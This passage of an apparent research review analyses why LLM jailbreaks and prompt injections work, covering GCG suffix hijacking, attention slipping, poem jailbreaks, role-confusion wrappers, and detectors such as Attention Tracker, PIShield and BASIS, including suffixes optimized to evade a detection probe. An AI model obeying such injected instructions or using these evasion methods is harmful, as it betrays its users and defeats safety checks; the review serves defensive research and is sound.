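The architecture makes part of this result predictable. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the request tokens get no information from the suffix. If the block covers every layer, the template tokens end up in almost the same state as without the suffix, except that they are further from the request. The model should therefore begin its answer roughly as it would for the plain request, which it refuses.

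In the experiment, the attack almost never recovered from a poor start, even though the answer tokens could still attend directly to the suffix. This result could not have been predicted from the architecture alone.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the block with an affirmative answer prefilled, to check whether cutting attention simply breaks the model. A broken model would fail to produce harmful text even after a prefilled "Sure". If the model complies, it has lost only the suffix's help in starting the answer. They describe the mechanism as shallow, and it does seem to depend on a few positions just before the answer begins.

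A knockout shows that an attack needs a route. Activation patching can test whether the information passing along that route is also enough. If copying values from a successful attack makes a refused prompt succeed, those values were sufficient in that setting. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran their patching test on 300 matched pairs of prompts. The matching matters because prompts with different requests could lead to different outcomes for reasons unrelated to the suffix. Even a perfect result would not show what the copied values represent, since they contain everything the suffix passed on, including anything unrelated to refusal.

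### The dominance score

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues needed a number for how strongly each one acts on the template tokens. Their dominance score uses contributions instead of weights. Take one template position in one layer. Adding up over the heads $h$, the contribution of input position $j$ is

$$c_j = \sum_h \alpha^h_j f^h(x_j),$$

and the total attention output is $y = \sum_j c_j$. Now divide the input into groups, such as the request, the suffix and the template tokens themselves, and add the contributions within each group $G$ to get $c_G$. The group's dominance is the length of its projection onto the total, as a fraction of the total's own length:

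$$D_G = \frac{c_G \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

The scores of all the groups add up to 1, because the group vectors add up to $y$ and $y \cdot y = \lVert y \rVert^2$.

Suppose that there are only two groups and only two dimensions. The suffix contributes $(3, 1)$ and the instruction contributes $(1, -1)$, so the total is $(4, 0)$, with a squared length of 16. The scores are

$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{3 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 0}{16} = 0.75, \qquad D_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{1 \cdot 4 + (-1) \cdot 0}{16} = 0.25.$$

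A score can also be negative or greater than 1. If the suffix contributed $(5, 0)$ and the instruction $(-1, 0)$, the total would again be $(4, 0)$, but the scores would be 1.25 and −0.25, because the instruction's contribution points in the opposite direction from the total.

The first example also shows that the score can miss an effect on refusal. In the second dimension, the suffix contributes 1 and the instruction contributes −1, so they cancel. If this dimension controls refusal, with negative values favoring it, the suffix has canceled the instruction's entire push toward refusal, which a successful jailbreak has to do. Yet the scores would be the same if the contributions were $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ and neither group affected refusal. This is because dominance measures a group's share of the whole attention output, most of which may be unrelated to refusal.

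The GCG suffixes were about 1.5 times as dominant as other suffixes. Among the GCG suffixes, dominance had a rank correlation of 0.55 with universality, the number of requests a suffix works on. Ben-Tov and colleagues conclude that the suffixes "hijack" the template tokens and that the more universal ones do so more strongly.

### What a correlation of 0.55 leaves open

A rank correlation of 0.55 is moderate. Its square is 0.30, so a suffix's rank by dominance accounts for about 30% of the variance in its rank by universality. If both quantities followed a joint normal distribution, the more dominant of two randomly drawn suffixes would unlock more requests about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation is useful for describing a large collection of suffixes but not for explaining why one particular suffix worked.

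Some of the remaining variation probably comes from the direction of a suffix's influence, which dominance doesn't measure unless it affects the total. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2026) examines why suffixes work on requests and models they were not optimized for. Three properties correlated strongly with success: how much the request activates the refusal direction without a suffix, how far the suffix pushes the model's internal state away from refusal, and how far it shifts that state in directions unrelated to refusal. The first is a property of the request, so no measurement of the suffix alone could capture it.

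The correlation also doesn't show that dominance causes universality, since a long search might produce suffixes that have both. Ben-Tov and colleagues got better evidence by changing the dominance. When they suppressed hijacking, attack success fell by at least half, and when they strengthened it, the universality of some suffixes rose by up to five times.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports a similar two-way effect and connects it to refusal. Tokens in optimized suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Reducing the influence of these sinks lowered attack success by up to 84%, and increasing it raised attack success by up to 276%. These figures are maximums, and the typical effect may be much smaller. The sinks act along the refusal direction and weaken the refusal signal layer by layer, so they affect the model's output, unlike the separators in BERT.

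### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), who also developed Token Highlighter, studied the same kind of attack by focusing on the request. *Attention Slipping* reports that jailbreaks succeed as the model's attention to the harmful part of the prompt decreases. This decrease is measured across the steps of the attacker's search, not across the model's answer.

Their measure starts with the attention that the last input position, $n$, gives to the request. For head $h$ in layer $l$, they add up the weights on all the tokens of the request,

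$$p^{h,l} = \sum_{i \in \text{request}} \alpha_{n,i}^{(l,h)},$$

and divide the value with the jailbreak text present, $p_a^{h,l}$, by the value for the request alone, $p_b^{h,l}$. They call this ratio the attention rate. If a head gave the plain request a weight of 0.40 and gives it 0.12 inside a jailbreak, the rate is 0.3.

Hu and colleagues ran GCG on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, a 60-token suffix and 2,000 steps. In all four models, the attention rates fell between the start and the end of the search. In Gemma2-9B, the median rate over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3.

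The drop from 0.8 to 0.3 must come from which tokens were in the suffix, because the suffix had 60 tokens throughout the experiment. Keeping the length fixed matters because attention weights add up to 1, so any extra text can take attention away from the request. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 20-token request and 10 template tokens, the request would get 67% of it. Adding 60 tokens would cut that share to 22%, an attention rate of 0.33.

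It is less clear that the drop caused any jailbreaks. In a later test with largely the same settings and no defense, GCG succeeded on only 11% of requests for Llama3.1-8B, and Hu and colleagues also count Gemma2-9B among the models that strongly resist it. Attention fell in these models too, and the paper's clearest example comes from one of them, so a large fall in attention is apparently not enough for a jailbreak. It would help to know whether attention fell further in successful attacks than in failed ones on the same model.

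The median also gives all heads equal weight. A head whose attention to the request falls from 0.40 to 0.12 counts as much as one whose attention falls from 0.004 to 0.0012, and a head unrelated to refusal counts as much as one that drives it.

#### Other attacks, run backwards

Hu and colleagues also tested AutoDAN and many-example prompts with eight invented exchanges. These attacks do not leave a clear sequence of prompts from failure to success, so the researchers started with finished jailbreaks and replaced a random 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the added text with the letter "x". The less text they masked, the more often the attacks succeeded and the less attention the request received. GCG prompts showed the same pattern.

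This supports the claim that slipping is not limited to suffixes, but the comparison is weak. A string of x's contains almost no information, so practically any meaningful text would draw more attention. A harmless story of the same length might lower the attention rate as much as a role-play jailbreak. Without such a control, the experiment shows that the added text affects both attack success and attention to the request, but not that one depends on the other.

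A test of two defenses, Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM, has the same problem. Both alter parts of the prompt, and stronger settings lowered attack success and raised the attention rate. But weakening or scrambling the attack text would probably do both even if attention to the request had no influence on whether the attack succeeds. Hu and colleagues then built their own defense, attention sharpening, which concentrates the model's attention on fewer input tokens.

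Other evidence for a general shift in attention is less precise. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares attention maps averaged over benign prompts with maps averaged over jailbreak prompts in three models. It finds consistent changes in limited parts of the maps, but presents them only as qualitative support. Some prompt injection detectors also rely on shifts in attention.

### An optimized string before the request

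If slipping were necessary for jailbreaks, the position of the optimized string should not matter much. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) adapted GCG to place the string before the request. On 100 AdvBench requests, these prefixes had an attack success rate of 83% on Vicuna 7B, compared with 91% for ordinary suffixes, and 35% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 40%. On Qwen2.5-7B the prefixes did better, at 60% against 45%.

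Optimized jailbreak suffixes and prefixes produced quite different attention patterns. Eddoubi and colleagues averaged the attention weights from the target answer's tokens to the optimized string and to the request. Successful suffixes received more attention than the request in later layers, as earlier work had found. With successful prefixes, the request received more attention in most layers, even though the model had been jailbroken. The prefix received more attention only in early layers, and looking at these layers did not resolve the mismatch in every case.

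The order of the tokens suggests why a successful jailbreak prefix can receive little late attention. The request comes after the prefix, so the prefix can change the internal states of the request's tokens before the template tokens or the answer attend to them. Heavy attention to the request would then pass on information that the prefix had already altered. A suffix comes after the request, so it can't change those states and has to act directly on the template tokens or the answer. Late attention weights alone would therefore make a successful prefix appear barely involved.

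The prefix results don't quite refute attention slipping, because Eddoubi and colleagues compared two parts of one prompt with each other, while Hu and colleagues compared one part before and after the attack. Suppose the request gets 60% of a head's attention on its own, but only 40% once a prefix is added, with the prefix getting 20%. The request still gets twice as much attention as the prefix, but its attention rate has fallen to 0.67. The prefix results do show that researchers have to account for the position of the attack text before treating attention as an explanation.

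The knockout result of Ben-Tov and colleagues also applies less fully to prefixes. Blocking attention from a prefix to the template tokens would still let the prefix influence those tokens indirectly, through the request. The same is true of role-play frames and invented exchanges, most of which come before the request.

### Poems and other literary jailbreaks

Rewriting a harmful request as a poem is a different kind of attack, because it may leave no separate request for the model to ignore. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied why it works on Qwen3-14B with reasoning mode off. They used another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, to turn 1,197 harmful prose prompts from the AILuminate benchmark into 1,200 poems. Three LLM judges graded the answers, and people checked the grades. The prose prompts succeeded 10.44% of the time and the poems 46.92%.

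Sorokoletova and colleagues first tested whether particular poetic devices explained why jailbreak poems succeed. Using 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts, they removed devices such as alliteration, rhyme and inverted word order from the poems and added them to the prose. A typical device changed the outcome in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme led to refusals for 5 of 30 previously successful poems, and adding it made 7 of 30 previously refused prose prompts succeed. However, those seven prompts succeeded because making the lines rhyme had required replacing explicit harmful words with milder ones, not because of the rhyme itself.

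A vocabulary test supported this reading. Adding the prose's harmful terms to the poems and removing them from the prose changed the outcomes, but swapping fairly neutral words did not. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the poems work because unusual stylistic features accumulate and the words that safety training has taught the model to react to are missing. One poem still worked after they removed several devices and failed only when nearly all were gone. Removing one device at a time can therefore miss the cause, as with interchangeable frames.

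They then recorded attention over the first 50 tokens of each answer. To compare prompts of different lengths, they sorted each prompt's tokens into six groups, including figurative language, punctuation and the harmful directive itself. They took the largest attention weight given by any of the 40 heads and averaged it separately for each combination of token group, answer stage (three in all) and layer cluster (four in all). This gave $6 \times 3 \times 4 = 72$ numbers per prompt.

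A simple classifier trained on these numbers could tell poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Predicting whether the model would give a harmful answer was much harder. Accuracy was 67.3% for prose and 65.8% for poems, compared with 53% for always predicting a safe answer. More flexible classifiers did no better. So the model's attention clearly differs between poems and prose, but this difference has little to do with whether a poem succeeds as a jailbreak.

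The contrast may exaggerate how much the model's attention responds to poetic style, because the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts. A longer prompt spreads the same attention over more tokens, so the average weight per token should fall, and a classifier could use this to recognize poems regardless of their style. Consistent with this, the strongest sign of prose was attention to punctuation and to function words such as articles and prepositions, which occur in both formats. Longer prose prompts would be a good control.

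The weak prediction of harmful answers is also hard to interpret, because the 72 numbers leave out a lot. One of the four clusters combines 33 of the model's 40 layers, and taking the largest weight hides which head produced it. Most of the measurements also concern attention from answer tokens, while the route that Ben-Tov and colleagues identified ends at the template tokens before the answer. The averages could easily have hidden a strong signal in a few heads at that point. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest instead that the computations relevant to safety happen mostly outside attention, in the MLPs and the residual stream, which is also possible.

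The study relies on attention weights, and Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge an older dispute about whether these weights explain a model's predictions. In 2019, researchers found that the weights correlate only weakly with gradient-based measures of importance and that quite different patterns of attention can produce the same prediction. Others replied that year that the weights do explain something if the alternative patterns have to be realistic. Using the weights as features for a classifier avoids part of the dispute, because a feature can predict an outcome without causing it.

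### One mechanism or several?

| | Suffix hijacking | Attention slipping | Literary jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Optimized suffixes | Optimized suffixes, AutoDAN, many-example prompts | Harmful requests rewritten as poems |
| Models | Mainly Gemma2-2B | Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | Qwen3-14B |
| Measurement | Contribution of the suffix to the template tokens | Weight on the request from the last input token | Average weights on six kinds of prompt token |
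| Main result | Blocking the route nearly always restores refusal | Median attention rate falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in Gemma2-9B | Attention predicts format at 98.5% and harmful answers at about 66% |
| Direct change to the suspected route | Yes | Only through defenses | No |

For optimized suffixes, hijacking and slipping may well be the same event. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a suffix that takes up more attention leaves less for everything else. Arditi and colleagues had already seen both together in a preliminary analysis of one suffix on one model. In the heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction, attention shifted from the request to the suffix, and the heads' output along that direction fell.

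A jailbreak suffix could weaken the model's refusal signal by drawing attention away from the harmful request or by adding a signal that opposes refusal. Suppose the request's contribution to refusal equals the attention weight it receives. If the suffix reduces that weight from 0.6 to 0.2, the refusal signal falls to 0.2 even if the suffix contributes nothing itself. The signal also falls to 0.2 if the request keeps its weight of 0.6 in the heads that matter for refusal and the suffix contributes −0.4 through other heads. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much the request tokens and the suffix tokens each contribute along the refusal direction.

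Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery suggest in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism. They extracted a "jailbreak vector" from the internal activations for one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken other classes with quite different wording. But the attacks could act on attention in different ways and still have the same effect on a later refusal signal, in which case correcting that signal would work against all of them.

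*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that jailbreak text strongly suppresses one group of attention heads in Llama-3-70B while another group keeps contributing positively, so averaging over all heads would hide this difference.

The literary study gives little reason to explain poems the same way as other jailbreaks. Attention to the harmful directive was the most useful predictor of the outcome in both poems and prose, which is consistent with attention slipping, but the overall prediction was weak. The vocabulary tests also suggest, more simply, that a poem may never trigger a strong refusal signal because it lacks the usual warning words, in which case the attack would not need to draw attention away from anything.

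Researchers could test this by using the contribution-based measurements to compare successful poems with failed poems of the same length on the same requests. If the harmful passages in successful poems receive normal attention but contribute little to refusal, the problem is how the model represents those passages. If the passages would contribute strongly to refusal but receive little attention, poems work more like suffixes than the current evidence suggests.

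## Attention shifts caused by injected instructions

Attention shifts are easier to define for prompt injections than for jailbreaks, because the prompt contains a trusted instruction that the model should attend to. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that during an injection, certain attention heads shift their attention from the trusted instruction to the injected one. They call this the distraction effect, and their detector relies on it.

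### How Attention Tracker scores an input

Most heads show little distraction, so the method begins by choosing those that do:

1. Have GPT-4 write 30 ordinary sentences, and put each one after a simple instruction to say a random word.
2. Make an attacked copy of each input by appending an order to ignore that instruction and say something else.
3. For every head, measure the attention from the last token of the prompt to the trusted instruction and to the data.
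4. Keep the heads whose scores for normal and attacked inputs are far apart.
5. For a new input, average the scores of these heads, and raise an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

The score for each head is its focus score. If $I$ is the total attention weight on the trusted instruction and $D$ is the total weight on the data, then

$$F = \frac{I}{I + D}.$$

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.30 to the instruction and 0.10 to a harmless email. Its focus score is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If an injection in the email reverses the two weights, the score falls to 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, and a threshold of 0.5 would catch the attack. The remaining 0.60 goes to other tokens, such as those of the chat template, and is not counted in the score.

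A head passes the selection in step 4 if

$$(\mu_{\text{normal}} - k\,\sigma_{\text{normal}}) - (\mu_{\text{attacked}} + k\,\sigma_{\text{attacked}}) > 0,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores, and $k$ is 4 by default. Take a head with a mean of 0.75 on normal inputs and 0.25 on attacked ones, and standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05. The left side is 0.59 − 0.45 = 0.14, so the head stays. If the second standard deviation were 0.10, the result would be 0.59 − 0.65 = −0.06, and the head would be out even though the means are just as far apart. The rule also drops any head whose focus on the instruction rises under attack, however reliably it does so.

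On Llama 3 8B, the rule keeps 0.3% of the heads, or about three out of 1,024. With these heads, Hung and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.986 on deepset, a public collection of prompt injections, compared with 0.821 when averaging over every head. Raising $k$ to 5 left about one head and lowered the AUROC to 0.869.

The formula above comes from the code, not the paper. The paper defines the focus score as $I$ alone, averaged over the chosen heads, but Kawasaki and Lee (2026) report in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* that the public code divides by $I + D$. In the example, the paper's version gives 0.30 and 0.10, so both versions rank the two inputs the same way. They can disagree when an attention sink takes up most of a head's attention. With weights of 0.06 on the instruction and 0.02 on harmless data, the ratio is still 0.75, but $I$ alone is 0.06, which is below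 the attacked email's 0.10.

The choice probably matters little in practice. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on six versions of this measurement, including both of these, and got almost the same accuracy from all six. A bug that Kawasaki and Lee found in the original code may be more serious, because it misplaced the boundaries between instruction and data for some models.

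### High accuracy on short prompts

Hung and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their method's AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 on the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on deepset. The deepset inputs come without a trusted instruction, so the researchers added one in the same form as the instruction used to select heads. When they replaced it with each of 13 other sentences on Qwen2, the AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.972, compared with 0.979 for the original. The method therefore does not depend on that exact instruction, though it worked best with it.

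Kawasaki and Lee reproduced the high accuracy on deepset, with an average AUROC of 0.97, but got only 0.57 on AgentDojo, where the injections sit inside long tool outputs. They also object to calling Attention Tracker "training-free", because it needs labeled examples to select the heads.

A deployed detector also needs a threshold chosen in advance. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran Attention Tracker at a fixed threshold on four benchmarks of short prompts. It raised no false alarms but missed 53% to 100% of the attacks. The missed attacks may still have scored lower than the clean inputs, but not low enough to fall below the threshold.

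The method also needs extra memory, because fast implementations of attention compute the weights without ever storing the full table of them. Kawasaki and Lee found that keeping the table for a 2,048-token input raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. Since the detector uses only the last token's weights, better code could avoid much of this increase.

It is less certain that distraction explains why injections work. Hung and colleagues compared several attack strategies and found that the more successful ones left less total attention on the trusted instruction. This is a correlation across a handful of strategies, and they did not test whether restoring attention to the instruction made the attacks fail. The focus score also uses attention weights rather than contributions, so a lower score does not by itself mean that the data had more influence on the answer.

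### Recognizing an injection and being influenced by it

PIShield, the detector that Zou and colleagues propose, runs the data through an LLM without the user's task and reads the residual stream at the last token. A linear classifier, trained on 10,000 clean and 10,000 injected samples, then predicts whether the data contains an injected instruction. On average, it flagged 0.5% of clean inputs and missed 1.4% of injected ones. The classifier did not perform well at any layer of a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, which suggests that it relies on the model's ability to recognize instructions.

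PIShield's design detects whether injected instructions are present but shows little about how much they influence the model under attack. The LLM that reads the data does not have to be the attacked model, because a small open model can screen inputs for a closed one. PIShield may also flag legitimate instructions, such as a colleague's emailed request to send a file by Friday.

Gupta and Tembey compared five signals, including Attention Tracker and PIShield, on Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Of the 2,000 attacks on Gemma, 569 succeeded, compared with 800 on Qwen. Every input consisted of a labeled task followed by labeled external content. An LLM judged each response twice, and a further pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. Gupta and Tembey fixed all the detectors' scores before adding the judged outcomes, so no detector learned from them.

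The other three signals were:

- an exposure probe, which predicts from the state just before the answer whether an agent has just read an injection;
- a role probe, which measures how much the untrusted text resembles a system message inside the model;
- the Jacobian lens (J-lens), an Anthropic method that translates internal activations into words the model could go on to output. Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on these words, partly from the first 20 tokens of the response, so this signal cannot stop an answer before it starts.

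The table gives the AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the same benign inputs. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.01 to 0.03 either way.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
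| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones on both models, while J-lens and PIShield detected failed attacks better. Gupta and Tembey explain this by distinguishing whether the model recognizes an injection from whether the injection influences its answer. Because a crude injection, such as an order to drop all rules, is easy to recognize, it produces a strong presence signal and the model may refuse it. An instruction that blends into a support ticket may produce a weaker presence signal and still influence the answer. The model has to draw on the data to follow that instruction, and Attention Tracker measures attention to the data at the position where the answer begins.

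The exposure probe does not fully fit this explanation. Like PIShield, it was trained to detect whether injected instructions were present, yet it performed better on successful attacks, by 0.24 on Gemma. Gupta and Tembey trained it on agent runs and then applied it to a quite different prompt format, so it may have detected something other than the presence of injected instructions here.

The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, length and type, any of which could affect the scores. Gupta and Tembey had strengthened some failed attacks by appending a passage that presented the injected instruction as authoritative, and 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma (41%) had such a passage. Text near the end of the prompt could easily draw attention whether or not the model obeys it. But the added passage cannot be the main reason for Attention Tracker's pattern, because only 53 of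 the 800 successes on Qwen had it and the gap there was just as large.

The results also may not apply to the original detectors, because Gupta and Tembey adapted several of them to the common format and gave PIShield the whole prompt, including the user's task, which is itself an instruction. They used a single template and two models of similar size. They revised attacks only to make the models comply, without using the detectors' scores, so the experiment does not show how well an attacker who knew about Attention Tracker could evade it by trying to keep attention on the trusted instruction.

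Across all 2,000 Gemma attacks together, PIShield was the better detector, with an AUROC of 0.935 compared with 0.707 for Attention Tracker. A developer who wants to block every injection would prefer PIShield on that model, but has more reason to look at attention if the goal is to know which injections are about to take control.

### Predicting which injections will succeed

Qin and colleagues test the distinction more directly. Their system, BASIS, has one probe for whether an injection is present and another for whether the model will follow it, which they call a breach. Both take the focus scores of all the heads as a vector $F$ and compute a probability from a weighted sum:

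$$p_{\text{present}} = \sigma(w_p \cdot F + b_p), \qquad p_{\text{breach}} = \sigma(w_b \cdot F + b_b),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The presence probe trains on clean and attacked inputs. The breach probe trains only on attacked ones, with labels from running the model and checking whether it carried out the injected instruction. BASIS rejects an input only if both probabilities are above their thresholds.

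Across six open models and four tasks, the presence probe had an AUROC of 1.000. When Qin and colleagues used its score to tell successful attacks from failed ones, the AUROC was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe. Comparing successful attacks directly with failed ones gives stronger evidence than a comparison with benign inputs.

The difference matters for users because an injected email or web page may still contain something they need. In a sentiment classification task with the plainest prompt, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks. Attention Tracker rejected all 322 of these, while BASIS rejected about 40. But BASIS also let through 8 attacks that succeeded. With the two most protective prompts, the model resisted all 500 attacks and BASIS rejected almost none of them.

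These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Attention Tracker measures influence. Qin and colleagues found that it detected injections perfectly, including failed ones, on all six models, whereas its AUROC on failed attacks in Gupta and Tembey's test was below 0.7. The difference is probably due to the kind of attack. Qin and colleagues used standard formats, such as explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions, which are close to the examples that Attention Tracker uses to select its heads. Such orders may draw attention in those heads even when the model disregards them. A low focus score therefore doesn't prove that the injection influenced the model. Better proof comes from changing the input and checking whether the model's action changes, as deletion-based guardrails do.

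Qin and colleagues also find that, on Qwen3-8B, the presence probe uses only about 10 heads, while the breach probe typically uses 100 to 300, and that the two sets of weights are nearly orthogonal. The orthogonality only weakly supports their conclusion that noticing an injection and being hijacked by it are distinct internal phenomena. The model has more than a thousand heads, so a probe with 10 of them would be nearly orthogonal to most other probes even if its heads were chosen at random. The training method also penalizes extra heads, so a probe can leave out a head that carries the same information as one it includes.

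The right labels matter more than having two probes. A single probe trained to predict breaches from clean and attacked inputs together reached an AUROC of 0.949, almost as high as the dedicated breach probe. Labels also take the most work, because they require generating and checking an answer for every attack in the training set.

The breach probe can also help developers compare prompts. Qin and colleagues averaged its predictions over many attacks to score each prompt template, and the scores had a rank correlation of −0.99 with the actual attack success rate (ASR). Marking the boundary between instruction and data gave inconsistent protection. Repeating the task and adding an explicit safety rule usually cut the ASR by 30 to 70 percentage points. Developers could also compare templates by counting successful attacks, but the probe gives an estimate without generating new answers.

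An attacker with access to the breach probe can evade it more often. On one task, 24% of attacks using GCG suffixes optimized to evade the probe succeeded undetected, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks.

### Injected text that resembles a trusted role

Attention scores can show that the model is attending to the data, but not why it would treat the data as an instruction. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) proposes that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds. Chat templates put tags around text to mark its role, such as system, user or tool. A user's message carries authority, whereas a tool's output should only supply information. If a command in a web page sounds like something a user would write, the model may represent it as user text despite the tool tags.

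To measure this, the researchers wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each role's tags in turn. They then trained a linear probe to predict the role from the model's internal state at each token. Since the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. It gives each token a probability for every role, and they call the probability for the user role "Userness".

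They then put real user messages inside tool tags. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in four open models, and the probability for the tool role never exceeded 20%. If the models had identified roles by the tags, Userness should have dropped to around zero.

Ye and colleagues linked Userness to successful attacks using a gpt-oss-20b agent that had to summarize a web page. The page contained a hidden command to leak a file. They kept the command fixed but surrounded it with 212 different wrappers, some of which stated that the text came from the user, and measured Userness on the command alone. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

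Userness still predicted success in a logistic regression that controlled for the role the wrapper claimed. The Userness coefficient was 6.01, so a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. This makes it less likely that wrappers naming the user were better attacks for some other reason.

A similar pattern appeared when the inserted text imitated the model's own reasoning. When Ye and colleagues had another LLM rewrite these forgeries in a different style while keeping the argument, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments in the model's style succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). The models apparently did not evaluate the argument much once it resembled their own reasoning. These tests put the forgery in the user's message, so they concern jailbreaks more than injections.

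Both experiments change the text and observe the result, so they are good evidence that style and claimed roles affect success, but weaker evidence that the effect works through the internal role representation. A wrapper might also make the command more prominent, or make it look less like the attacks used in training. A stricter experiment would keep the wording fixed, use activation patching to change only the Userness of the command, and check whether the agent still leaks the file.

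Role scores also need careful interpretation in new settings. The role probe in Gupta and Tembey's comparison measures resemblance to the system role, not the user role. Ye and colleagues found that in gpt-oss-20b this resemblance depended mainly on position. It was high at the start of the input and fell steadily afterwards, with or without system tags. If Qwen and Gemma behave the same way, longer external content would get a lower average score regardless of its meaning, and part of the role probe's result could come from the length of the attacks.

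## Finding the internal changes that restore refusal

One way to explain a successful jailbreak is to change the model's internal state until the model refuses, then look at what had to change. Kumar and Ahuja do this with LOCA, a method that gives a local explanation for each jailbreak prompt.

LOCA starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It copies small parts of the model's internal state from the refused request to the jailbreak, one at a time, until the model begins its response the way it began its refusal.

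### Choosing what to change

Copying a token's whole internal state would explain little even if it restored refusal, so LOCA copies one feature at a time. The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool trained to rewrite an internal state $h$ as a sum of a few active features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k v_k.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and each feature $k$ has a fixed direction $v_k$ and a strength $z_k$, which is zero for most features at any one token. People label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. One feature might respond to requests for code, another to descriptions of violence.

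LOCA works within a single layer:

1. Run both prompts. Record the internal states and the probabilities for the first output token.
2. Pair each jailbreak token with a token of the refused prompt. The jailbreak is usually longer, so LOCA repeats tokens of the refused request until the lengths match. If the jailbreak is shorter, LOCA skips some. The chat-template tokens after the request are identical in both prompts and pair up one to one.
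3. For every token and every feature, estimate how far copying that feature's value would move the output toward the refusal.
4. Make the best change and run the rest of the model again.
5. Recompute the estimates and repeat.

To compare the outputs, Kumar and Ahuja use the KL divergence between the first-token probabilities of the refused prompt, $p_o$, and those of the jailbreak, $p_j$:

$$KL(p_o \,\|\, p_j) = \sum_t p_o(t) \log\frac{p_o(t)}{p_j(t)}.$$

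It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The estimate in step 3 is a slope multiplied by a distance:

$$d(i, v) = \big[\nabla_{h_{j,i}} KL(p_o \,\|\, p_j) \cdot v\big]\,\big[(h_{o,m(i)} - h_{j,i}) \cdot v\big],$$

where $h_{j,i}$ is the jailbreak's state at token $i$ and $h_{o,m(i)}$ is the state of the paired token in the refused prompt. LOCA picks the most negative value.

Suppose the slope along a feature is 0.5, and its value is 3 in the jailbreak and 1 in the refused prompt. The estimate is 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1, so copying the refused prompt's value into the jailbreak should lower the divergence by about 1. A feature with a slope of 2 but a difference of only −0.1 would have an estimate of −0.2. LOCA therefore favors features that affect the output and differ substantially between the prompts.

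The estimate saves a lot of computation. In one of Kumar and Ahuja's examples, the jailbreak has more than 670 tokens and the SAE has more than 125,000 features, so there are over 80 million possible changes. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all of them. Kumar and Ahuja compared the estimates with the real effects of 28,000 patches on Llama and found a correlation of 0.81, with the largest errors in the earliest layer they tested.

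### Why the estimates need updating

SAE directions overlap, because there are far more features than dimensions. If LOCA copies the value along a direction $v_1$ of length one, it also changes the state's value along any similar direction $v_2$ at the same token. With $\delta$ for the original difference between the paired states, the difference that remains along $v_2$ is

$$v_2 \cdot \delta - (v_1 \cdot v_2)(v_1 \cdot \delta).$$

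If both differences start at 2 and the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the first change reduces the second difference to 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2. A method that ranked all the changes at the start would still count the second one at full value.

Changes at different tokens can duplicate each other too. Suppose changes A and B would each lower the divergence by 1.0 but pass on the same information, while change C would lower it by 0.8 independently. Taking the top two changes from a fixed ranking selects A and B, which lower the divergence by only 1.0 in total. LOCA recomputes the effects after applying A, finds that B now adds almost nothing, and picks C instead, for a total of 1.8. The same redundancy makes leave-one-out scores misleading when a prompt contains two interchangeable role-play frames.

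### Six changes on Llama

The test prompts come from *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024), which applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts. Kumar and Ahuja set aside a fifth of these for testing. For each model, they kept the pairs in which HarmBench's automatic grader judged that the plain request failed and the jailbreak succeeded. They allowed up to 20 changes per prompt and counted a success when the most likely first output token was the same as for the refused prompt.

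| Model | Eligible pairs | Layers where LOCA restored refusal | Average changes |
|---|---|---|---|
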